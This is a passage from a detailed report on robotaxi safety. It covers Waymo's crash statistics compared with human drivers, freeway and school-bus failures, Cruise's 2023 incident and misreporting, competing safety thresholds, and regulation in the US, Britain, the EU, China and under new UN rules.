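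A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 6 percent chance of doing that well. This result is encouraging but falls just short of the usual 95 percent confidence standard, and the human figure is not adjusted for location. Waymo does not yet claim a lower death rate. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will need about 2 billion miles.

The 95 percent fall in serious crashes also does not necessarily mean that deaths have fallen by as much. The hub's three serious crashes, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix, presumably include the two fatal ones from those areas. If so, two of the three were fatal, whereas the human figures suggest that about one in ten serious crashes is. These numbers are too small to prove much, but they do not support assuming that the ratio of deaths to injuries stays the same when a machine drives.

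### Who checks the figures

Waymo's employees chose the method, wrote most of the papers behind it and run the hub. Henry Liu, who runs Mcity, told Zipper that he had seen no "unbiased, transparent analysis" of the safety of autonomous vehicles and that researchers lacked the raw data. Waymo replied that it publishes its crash and location data.

Outsiders can check only part of Waymo's safety record. Federal rules require the company to report its crashes to NHTSA, and Waymo's safety hub identifies each report, so outsiders can look up a crash and dispute how Waymo classified it. Journals have also reviewed and published the methods. Waymo (2025) disclosed and corrected an error in one of its data files, which had left eight crashes out of the injury category, although the rates on the website were right. But the mileage figures come from Waymo alone, and outsiders can't examine the sensor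 recordings to see what happened in a crash.

The IIHS study, published six months after Zipper's article, partly answers Liu's objection. Teoh and colleagues took 1,692 reports from all companies with Level 4 vehicles and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then removed those that happened off public roads, with the automation switched off, or without a real crash, and two with too little information. For each of the remaining 736, three researchers judged from the description whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. If no two agreed, all three discussed the case. They answered yes or maybe for only 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars driving without a human.

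That made Waymo's rate 68 percent lower than human drivers', and its injury-crash rate 81 percent lower. The second figure almost matches the hub's, although the study did not use Waymo's benchmark. The results varied by city, from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35 percent fewer in San Francisco and slightly more in Austin, where Waymo had only two crashes. The study found no reduction in crashes with cyclists, but that result is based on only three crashes, and the hub's larger sample shows a clear reduction.

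The researchers had to judge many crashes from vague or censored descriptions, and they relied on Waymo's mileage figures. Even so, two groups using different methods found large reductions in crashes. Zipper's headline claim that nobody knows whether robotaxis are safer still holds for deaths, but it no longer holds for Waymo's injury crashes on city streets.

### Empty cars and changing software

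Another reason for doubt, Koopman told Zipper, is that Waymo's cars drive about half their California miles without passengers, so fewer people are aboard to be hurt. Nearly half the Waymo cars that crashed in the IIHS sample were empty, and 81 percent of their crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55 percent when somebody was aboard.

Waymo cars sometimes drive with nobody inside, so fewer people are at risk in a crash. This must account for part of the 82 percent reduction in injury crashes, but it can't account for most of it. Airbags also deploy in empty cars, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by 82 percent too. An empty car is as dangerous to pedestrians as an occupied one, and injury crashes involving pedestrians fell by 93 percent.

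Koopman and Liu also object that the hub combines miles driven on many software releases. Koopman thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates. Waymo answers that dividing the miles into smaller groups would leave too few crashes to compare.

Comparing successive versions of the hub gives a rough check on whether serious injuries have increased recently, and it shows no increase. Through December 2025, Waymo reported 92 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, or 35 fewer, which implies 3 crashes against about 38 expected. By June the expected number had risen to 58, while Waymo's count was still 3. The newer software had therefore added no serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 20. Some police reports may be missing, and six good months cannot guarantee that the next release will be safe.

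### Choosing which humans to compare

The benchmark includes people who drive drunk, tired or while looking at their phones. Including them makes sense for estimating how Waymo's service changes the number of crashes, because they are on the road. But a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a careful friend needs a comparison with careful drivers. Teoh and colleagues warn that beating the human average does not by itself make a driverless car safe.

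Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. As a rough comparison, if such drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would still be about 64 percent lower than theirs.

Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, and Waymo studied insurance claims that other people made for damage or injury. Their first study covered 3.8 million driverless miles and found 76 percent fewer property damage claims than for human drivers, and no bodily injury claims. A later study covered about 25 million miles and found 88 percent fewer property claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims. The reductions were still 86 and 90 percent when the comparison was with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety features than older cars, so the age of other people's cars explains very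 little of Waymo's advantage.

Insurance claims are useful because they don't depend on whether anyone called the police, and they reflect who was liable. But some people who suffer minor damage never make a claim, and Waymo helped write the studies. The studies are best seen as support for the crash data, because their records are somewhat independent but their authorship is less so.

All these comparisons are per mile, but the number of people hurt also depends on how much the cars drive. With an injury crash rate of 0.67, against 3.77 for human drivers, Waymo's cars could drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced and still reduce crashes. Waymo miscalculates this margin when it argues that its service would have to increase total driving by more than 80 percent before it caused more crashes overall. A robotaxi ride that replaces a walk or a train journey, however,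 removes no human driving, so it adds a little risk however safe the car is. Whether the service prevents injuries therefore depends on how its riders would otherwise have traveled.

### What Tesla, Zoox and Baidu disclose

Nobody can do the same calculations for Waymo's rivals. American companies must report crashes to NHTSA, but no national rule requires them to report mileage. Waymo reports its mileage voluntarily and others do not, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

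Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, had 53 crashes in the IIHS sample, of which 10 were serious enough that someone might have reported them to the police. Without a mileage figure, those counts don't show whether its record is good or bad. The crash statistics Tesla promotes cover supervised cars, not its robotaxis. An IIHS spokesman told Zipper that there was too little data on Zoox's or Tesla's robotaxi service to draw conclusions. Baidu's main fleet is in China, where NHTSA's reporting rule does not apply, so researchers can't use this method to compare it with Waymo either.

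Waymo's results do not represent the whole industry. Cruise, owned by General Motors, ran driverless cars in San Francisco at the same time. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed under a Cruise car. The car did not recognize that someone was beneath it and pulled over to the curb, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually the safer way to stop, but a human driver would probably have stayed put in this case. California regulators fined Cruise after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about what happened, and General Motors closed the company in December 2024.

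### Back on the freeway for three months

The hub compares crashes only on surface streets, because Waymo has not driven enough freeway miles for a separate comparison. The 95 percent reduction is therefore not evidence about freeways, where Waymo had its most serious regulatory trouble.

*Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reproduces a passenger's post about a ride in May, before the construction-zone recall. The passenger wrote that the car "blasted through cones", swerved around large trucks and drove away from the police, leaving them feeling "utterly helpless". After the recall and software update, Waymo's cars began returning to freeways on July 29, according to *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026).

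The fix failed after just over three months. The three cars entered the closure on Highway 101 on November 5, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In the other incident behind California's ban, a Waymo car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

The ban took effect on November 11 and covers driverless testing as well as public service, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo's nationwide pause also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

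Waymo's point that nobody was hurt is relevant to how much harm its cars have done. But because nobody was hurt, crash statistics could not have revealed the problem. In those statistics, a mile in which a car drives through a row of workers without touching anyone counts as a safe mile.

Crash counts miss other failures too. In March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. The Verge Today points out that such incidents rarely appear in the data companies must report to the federal government. A death caused by such a delay would not appear in the hub's crash data.

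### The school-bus recall

American drivers must stop when a school bus is picking up or dropping off children with its lights flashing. Zipper reports that Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. Missy Cummings suggested that a faulty software update might have caused the problem. Waymo did not directly address this, but said every major update goes through rigorous testing and review.

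If Cummings is right, testing missed a new fault in a familiar situation. If not, the cars may have had the fault for some time without anyone noticing. Either way, the problem was discovered in public service, after more than 100 million driverless miles.

The recall did not end the violations. The Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin after a remote agent's wrong answer did so about a month later. The car had stopped correctly at first, so fixing how it recognized buses might not have helped. To make sure its cars stop for buses, a company has to check the software, the remote agents and how they work together.

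In Waymo's collision avoidance test, another road user starts every conflict, so the test leaves out closed lanes and stopped school buses. Waymo's earlier evidence was strongest on avoiding collisions that other people start, and the driverless record supports it there. The worst surprises in driverless service came when a car had to notice that a rule applied and obey it before any conflict began.

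### A low injury rate and unacceptable driving

The statistics and the regulator can both be right, because they measure different things. An injury rate is an average over all driving, so a behavior that is very dangerous but uncommon hardly affects it.

If a fleet illegally passed 50 stopped school buses a year, and one such pass in 10,000 hit a child, the fleet would hit one child every 200 years on average. That would be too rare to notice next to hundreds of avoided injury crashes. But if human drivers would have passed only 10 of the same buses, the fleet would be five times as dangerous as human drivers around school buses, even with 82 percent fewer injury crashes overall.

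The public can demand that Waymo fix its cars' failure to stop for school buses without giving up the injuries the fleet prevents elsewhere. The cars avoid crashes at intersections by monitoring the road and obeying signals, and they would still do so if they also stopped for school buses. The fleet's overall safety benefit is therefore not a reason for a regulator to tolerate the passes.

The risk per violation is also very uncertain. Nobody knows whether one in 500 illegal passes of a stopped school bus would hit a child, or one in 10,000. By the 3/n rule, even 50 violations without an injury would be compatible with a 6 percent chance of injury each time. Shared software makes it riskier still to wait for an injury before acting, because every car may repeat the mistake at the same kind of bus stop or lane closure. Police stop a drunk driver even if the trip has been uneventful so far,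 and much the same reasoning applies here.

Who bears the risk also matters. Passengers choose to ride in a robotaxi and share in its benefits, while a construction worker on Highway 101 has accepted the ordinary dangers of working near traffic but depends on the cones to keep cars out of the work zone.

Taking the cars off freeways could still lead to deaths, because some riders will go with human drivers instead. If Waymo's cars are as much safer than human drivers on freeways as they are on city streets, a long restriction will lead to injuries that its service would have prevented. Waymo can't yet show that they are, because it has no freeway benchmark.

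The trade-off would be easier to judge if the hub included figures on how many closures and school buses the cars encounter, how many they handle wrongly, and how human drivers compare.

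## Who decides that the evidence is enough

In 2026 Waymo could show 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets, but California still took Waymo's cars off the freeways. Whoever makes such a decision needs a threshold for acceptable safety and the legal power to enforce it. Governments differ on both, so the same cars can meet one government's threshold and fail another's.

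### Four possible thresholds

Suppose human drivers in a city injure 80 people in cars, 10 pedestrians and 10 cyclists per 100 million miles, or 100 people in all. Over the same distance, a driverless fleet injures 20 people in cars, 8 pedestrians and 14 cyclists, or 42 in all.

The fleet easily passes if it only has to be safer than the average driver. This is the simplest threshold to apply because crash records cover all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones.

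A stricter threshold is the safety of a careful and competent driver. If such drivers injured half as many people as the average driver, the fleet would still pass, with 42 injuries against their 50. Nobody knows the actual figure for careful drivers, so testers use reference drivers such as Waymo's NIEON instead.

If a fleet has to be safer than human drivers for every group of road users, one that injures more cyclists than human drivers do fails. This threshold stops a company from making its passengers safer by putting cyclists at greater risk. However, it takes more miles to apply, because each group suffers fewer injuries than the whole population. Some fleets will also fail by chance. If a regulator makes ten independent comparisons, each with a 5 percent chance of wrongly failing a good fleet, that fleet has about a 40 percent chance of failing at least one.

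British workplace law sets a different kind of threshold, requiring risks to be as low as reasonably practicable. A company must reduce a risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If a modest software change would prevent six of the 14 cyclist injuries, the company would have to make it, however well the fleet already compares with human drivers. This threshold suits problems that engineers can probably fix, such as cars illegally passing school buses. But by itself it sets no minimum level of safety, so a dangerous car that nobody could improve at reasonable cost might pass.

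The Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales consulted on three options for a legal standard: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and safer than the average driver. Some respondents thought all three were too low. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 then required the government to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make Britain's roads safer overall than they would be without these vehicles. The second aim takes account of robotaxi rides that replace train journeys instead of human driving.

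### The cost of waiting

A strict threshold can lead to deaths if it keeps a useful car off the road. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves tried to estimate how many in RAND's 2017 report *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, which used a model to compare 500 scenarios for how the cars might arrive, spread and improve.

Kalra and Groves compared allowing autonomous cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average American driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. Allowing them earlier could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. The earlier introduction saved more lives in nearly all scenarios in the short term and in all of them in the long term. Kalra called waiting for flawless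 cars "a clear example of the perfect being the enemy of the good", according to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*.

A much simpler calculation shows that the result depends heavily on how the cars improve. About 35,000 people a year were dying on American roads at the time. If driverless cars did a fifth of the driving, they would save about 700 lives a year by being 10 percent safer, and 6,300 by being 90 percent safer.

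Suppose that driverless cars allowed onto the road early take 10 years to become 90 percent safer, while those kept off it take 15. Over those 15 years, early launch saves 38,500 lives. If the cars take 15 years either way, early launch saves only 10,500. If a scandal then kept all driverless cars off the road for two more years, an additional 12,600 people would die, more than early launch had saved.

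Early deployment probably brings some benefit, but companies also learn from simulation and from cars with safety drivers. Nobody has measured how much faster their cars improve when they run a public driverless service.

A more practical objection is that a regulator could not tell whether a car was 10 percent safer than human drivers. By the formula in Kalra's earlier study, showing this would take about 51 billion miles of driving if measured by deaths, and about 720 million if measured by reported injuries. A regulator who adopted the policy would have to rely on predictions, and would probably approve some cars that were worse than human drivers.

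Early deployment also changes who gets hurt. In the example with cars that are 10 percent safer, driverless cars would kill 6,300 people a year in traffic where human drivers would have killed 7,000. Many of the 6,300 would have survived if people had been driving. A drunk driver is much safer taking a robotaxi home. For a careful driver whose own risk is half the average, a car with 90 percent of the average risk is 1.8 times as dangerous as driving their own car. Pedestrians are exposed to driverless cars whether or not they agree to it.

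Governments sometimes accept a technology that causes some deaths because it prevents more. Early airbags killed some children who would have survived without them, but they saved far more people, and engineers redesigned them. The comparison supports deploying autonomous vehicles early only where a regulator can detect new harm quickly and make companies fix it.

Waymo's injury record on city streets is now far better than Kalra and Groves's lowest threshold. So their argument matters most for Waymo's newer competitors and for places, such as freeways, where Waymo cannot yet show the same result.

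### How safe people want the cars to be

People tend to want much more than a 10 percent improvement. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu, 2019) surveyed residents of Tianjin, China, about which levels of fatal risk they would accept. Some judged self-driving cars and others judged human-driven ones. The self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe to be equally tolerable, or cause 75 to 80 percent fewer deaths.

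Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) ran three studies, with more than 4,500 participants, on why people want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers. They found that people are reluctant to rely on algorithms and that most consider themselves better drivers than average. Most people can't be much safer than the typical driver, so many must be overestimating themselves.

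In a survey that AAA, the American motoring association, published in February 2025, only 13 percent of US drivers said they would trust a self-driving car to carry them, up from 9 percent a year earlier. About six in ten were afraid to ride in one, though most respondents had probably never tried. Waymo's ridership shows that many people will use the cars where they are available, but its riders chose the service and may be unusually trusting.

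GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, summarizes a Japanese proposal for a lamp to show people outside a car that it is driving itself. In surveys in Japan, Britain, the United States and Germany, about 70 percent of respondents wanted a visible way to tell automated driving from manual driving.

A regulator can learn from polls like these which risks worry people, but not how safe a particular car is. If respondents want a car to be five times as safe as a human driver, someone still has to check whether it is.

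### Who submits, who checks and who can stop the cars

| Place | What the company provides | Who checks before launch | Who can stop the cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal level | Its own certification that the vehicle meets federal standards | Nobody | NHTSA, through investigations and recalls |
| California | Test mileage, a safety case and permit applications | Department of Motor Vehicles, and the Public Utilities Commission for passenger service | Either agency, by suspending a permit |
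| Great Britain, under the 2024 Act | Evidence for vehicle approval, authorization and an operator's license | Government authorities | Government, by suspending the authorization or license |
| European Union | Safety documents, test results and evidence of how it manages safety | A national approval authority | The approval authority; national or local authorities can restrict a service |
| China, under pilot programs | Technical documents and test results | Industry ministry for the vehicle; pilot cities for its use on the road | The ministry and the pilot cities |

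American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards. NHTSA writes those standards and investigates when a certified vehicle appears not to meet them, but it told Fortune (2025) that it does not "preapprove new technologies or vehicle systems". The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, not how well software drives. A car with a steering wheel, good brakes and bad driving software could therefore meet all of them, although NHTSA could order a recall if the software proved dangerous.

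In February 2026, Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace differing state rules with a federal framework, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*. NHTSA is also updating its guidance for companies, which will remain voluntary. It is considering chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and work zones, and is taking comments until July 31, 2027.

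In California, a company that has driven the required test miles applies to the Department of Motor Vehicles for permission to deploy its vehicles. It also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. The department can restrict a permit instead of revoking it, as it did with Waymo's freeway driving.

Britain regulates the vehicle and the service separately. Under the 2024 Act, a company must get approval for the vehicle and authorization for it to drive itself, and take legal responsibility for how it drives. When no one aboard is responsible for the driving, a licensed operator must also oversee the service. TRL's *Safety Monitoring Framework*, a proposal from a British transport research organization, would have the operator write a deployment safety case and share monitoring of the cars with the manufacturer. That could help with operational failures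 like the one during San Francisco's power cut. Gardner (2026), a lawyer who follows the field, wrote in July that the government still had to develop secondary legislation and guidance for authorization, operator licensing and monitoring.

In the European Union, an authority checks the vehicle before anyone may sell it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets out the procedure for fully automated vehicles. The manufacturer documents its design and safety management, the authority assesses these and tests the vehicle, and the manufacturer reports on safety after launch.

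The EU text adopted in 2022 also includes a numerical criterion, which is rare in this field. It suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative criterion, but allows manufacturers to justify other measures. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that is one death per 250 million miles, nearly three times as safe as the American average. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this rate on the road would take 30 million hours without a death, so before launch an authority has to use other evidence to judge whether a vehicle meets the criterion.

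The ETSC, a European road safety group, objected to part of the draft. It wanted manufacturers to base their criteria on recent crash data for the same area and type of service, since old national averages could let a new service make the roads more dangerous. It also wanted the criteria to be stricter than current safety levels. Both requests are sensible. Human driving has become safer over the decades, and a parking service should not get credit for avoiding highway crashes.

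China is moving toward more specific tests. Beijing Daily's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026) reported in June that the industry ministry had finished drafting a mandatory national standard and was seeking final approval. The draft sets separate minimum requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, adds rules on training and informing users, and standardizes test scenarios. Standard scenarios make companies easier to compare, but companies can also tune their cars to them.

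### The rules adopted in Geneva

On June 24, 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body that meets in Geneva, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes the main text, document ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/139. The document requires manufacturers to have a safety management system, carry out several kinds of testing, produce a safety case, and monitor their systems after launch.

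The safety management system is the set of procedures a manufacturer uses to find and control risks, from development until the vehicles leave service. Sidley's account of the January draft describes regular independent audits, both internal and external. An auditor might ask who learns that a car has entered a closed lane, how quickly, and whether that person can halt a software release. Bad answers would be a reason to doubt the company's other evidence, though even good answers would not show that the car recognizes traffic cones.

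Manufacturers must test in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and show that each simulation is credible. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) entry from two weeks before the vote records a proposed amendment that would require manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each set of simulation tools. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from May, would require a manufacturer to find the root cause of a crash during road testing and, if its system had contributed, show before approval that it had fixed the problem.

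The safety case must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk within its operational design domain. The authority can then ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests. All About Industries' *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles* contrasts this process with approval based on a single driving test.

After launch, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles and report safety problems to the authorities. The vehicles must also carry a recorder for safety-related events. The European Commission has since presented research on possible warning signs of a crash. A measure based on the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving in recordings of human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On this scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Such a measure could help detect risky following, but it would probably miss a car driving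 smoothly through a closed lane.

The rules adopt the careful-driver threshold but do not specify how to measure it. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes proposed guidance under which each manufacturer would explain how it determines what a competent and careful driver would do. The manufacturer could use a reference driver, standards of good driving behavior, or both, and the guidance would not recommend one method over another.

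The text sets few fixed pass marks. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a chair of the drafting group said the text relies more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. One provision in the January draft sounds absolute: "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". No manufacturer could demonstrate that for a large fleet over many years, so authorities will have to decide what level of risk is reasonable.

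This flexibility suits a fast-changing technology, because a fixed list of tests would soon be outdated. But two competent authorities could examine the same car and reach different conclusions.

### Two legal routes

The forum adopted the same technical requirements twice, because its members belong to two different treaties.

UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement that lets an authority in one country approve a vehicle type and requires the other countries that apply the regulation to accept the approval. CTV News reports that more than half of the agreement's 62 parties voted on it in June, all in favor.

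The United States, Canada and China do not belong to the 1958 agreement. They were among 13 countries that voted to add the rules to a 1998 agreement, as Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The 1998 agreement does not require countries to recognize each other's approvals. Each government decides how much of the rules to put into its own law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a government that decides it can't adopt them must tell the forum why.

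Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations. One obstacle is that federal law requires safety standards to be specific and objective, while a safety case depends on an assessor's judgment. The rules may still influence American companies that want to sell abroad.

In a formal treaty notice on July 30, the United Nations (2026) told governments that Regulation No. 185 will take effect unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months. That points to the end of January 2027. With 62 parties, 13 objections would stop it. UN News expected the regulation to take effect within about a month of the vote (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*), but the treaty notice is more reliable.

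Mutual recognition saves companies from seeking the same approval in dozens of countries, but it makes every country depend on the authority that granted the approval. A company could apply to the least demanding authority. The draft regulation included competence requirements for authorities, and when Switzerland asked which authorities they covered, Britain's representative replied that they applied only to those granting approvals. Those are the right authorities to cover, but any that are new to this work will need to hire people who can find the gaps in a long safety case.

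### Questions the UN rules leave open

*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the FIA, an international federation of motoring organizations, called the rules a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology". The drafting group apparently agrees, since it started planning a second phase within months.

In October 2026, Britain listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no corresponding instructions for assessing them. A manufacturer could have to meet a requirement that the authority has no agreed way to check. Britain also suggested considering rules for how a car must behave when expected remote help does not arrive, as happened at San Francisco's dark intersections.

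Japan raised the problem of end-to-end networks, whose decisions are hard to inspect and to reproduce after an accident. It proposed that the group first identify the issues, then discuss whether such systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the text.

The Netherlands proposed audited procedures for managing AI, covering training data, testing and changes to the model. One aim is to avoid requiring a new approval for every model update. This would suit companies that retrain their software every few weeks, but the authority would rely on the companies' procedures to catch an update that made the car worse.

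Even the definition of a road user is unsettled. In May an expert from Sentient Futures, an organization concerned with animals, proposed that the definition include animals. The draft already listed animal behavior among the things a car must handle, and some experts wondered whether the new wording would require cars to respond to insects. The experts agreed to discuss the proposal further.

### What Cruise left out

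All these systems depend on companies to report accurately, since the companies hold most of the data. A company can lose its permits if a regulator stops believing it, as Cruise did in California in 2023.

In the October 2 crash, a Cruise car stopped and then dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet while pulling over. The next day, Cruise employees met officials and played a video of the crash.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the full video but that internet problems had interfered in some meetings. The employees knew about the dragging but did not mention it, hoping the video would show it.

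The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24 because it considered the cars unsafe and concluded that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise had also left the dragging out of written reports to NHTSA. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay the agency a $1.5 million penalty. It later admitted to filing a false report and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine.

The dragging alone was a serious failure. The car had not correctly located the pedestrian, and it made a maneuver that is normally safe. Engineers could fix that fault, and Cruise recalled its software. The omission was harder to repair because it cast doubt on every other report. If a company reports three serious incidents in 10 million miles, the true number is three if it reports everything and six if it reports half. A regulator who has caught one omission no longer knows which figure to use.

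Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes it a crime for companies to withhold safety information or give false information, with heavier penalties in some cases where someone dies or is seriously injured. Penalties encourage companies to report what they know, but a regulator still needs access to the original recordings, because an accurate summary can leave out the worst part of a crash, such as the car dragging a pedestrian 20 feet.

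### The Cybercab's missing controls

Tesla's Cybercab raises another question about candor, which is whether a company has to explain the reasoning behind its own certification. The Cybercab is a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors permanently attached. Tesla began commercial service with a small number of them in Austin on September 3, 2026, and told NHTSA that they met all applicable federal standards.

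The agency announced an investigation the next day (Condon, 2026, *Federal regulators are investigating Musk’s new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch*). It covers about 1,000 vehicles (Insurance Journal, 2026, *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Nearly 1,000 Tesla Cybercabs*). According to the filing, as quoted by Electrek, "public information" prompted the investigation. NHTSA wants to see the technical data behind Tesla's certification and to know whether the company decided that some standards did not apply to a car without human controls.

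Tesla may have a reasonable case, since a rule about the position of a brake pedal protects nobody in a car that no human can drive. NHTSA considers some of the standards outdated and has begun eight revisions, including changes to the rules on brake pedals, windshield wipers, lighting and mirrors. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) reports that Tesla and the Trump administration both want to remove such barriers but may disagree about how fast. NHTSA said the existing standards remain in force until it finishes the revisions.

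The dispute over Tesla's Cybercab is about who may decide that a safety rule no longer applies. If each manufacturer can decide this privately, the public learns the reasons only when a regulator demands them, possibly after the cars are carrying passengers. In its announcement, NHTSA did not accuse Tesla of hiding anything or claim that the Cybercab drives badly.

A company that thinks a standard makes no sense for its vehicle can ask NHTSA for an exemption, but it must give its reasons beforehand. Zoox, whose robotaxi also lacks a steering wheel and pedals, originally certified that the vehicle met the federal standards, and NHTSA investigated. In August 2025 the agency granted Zoox an exemption for demonstration rides and closed the investigation. Zoox had to remove its claims that the vehicles complied with the standards.
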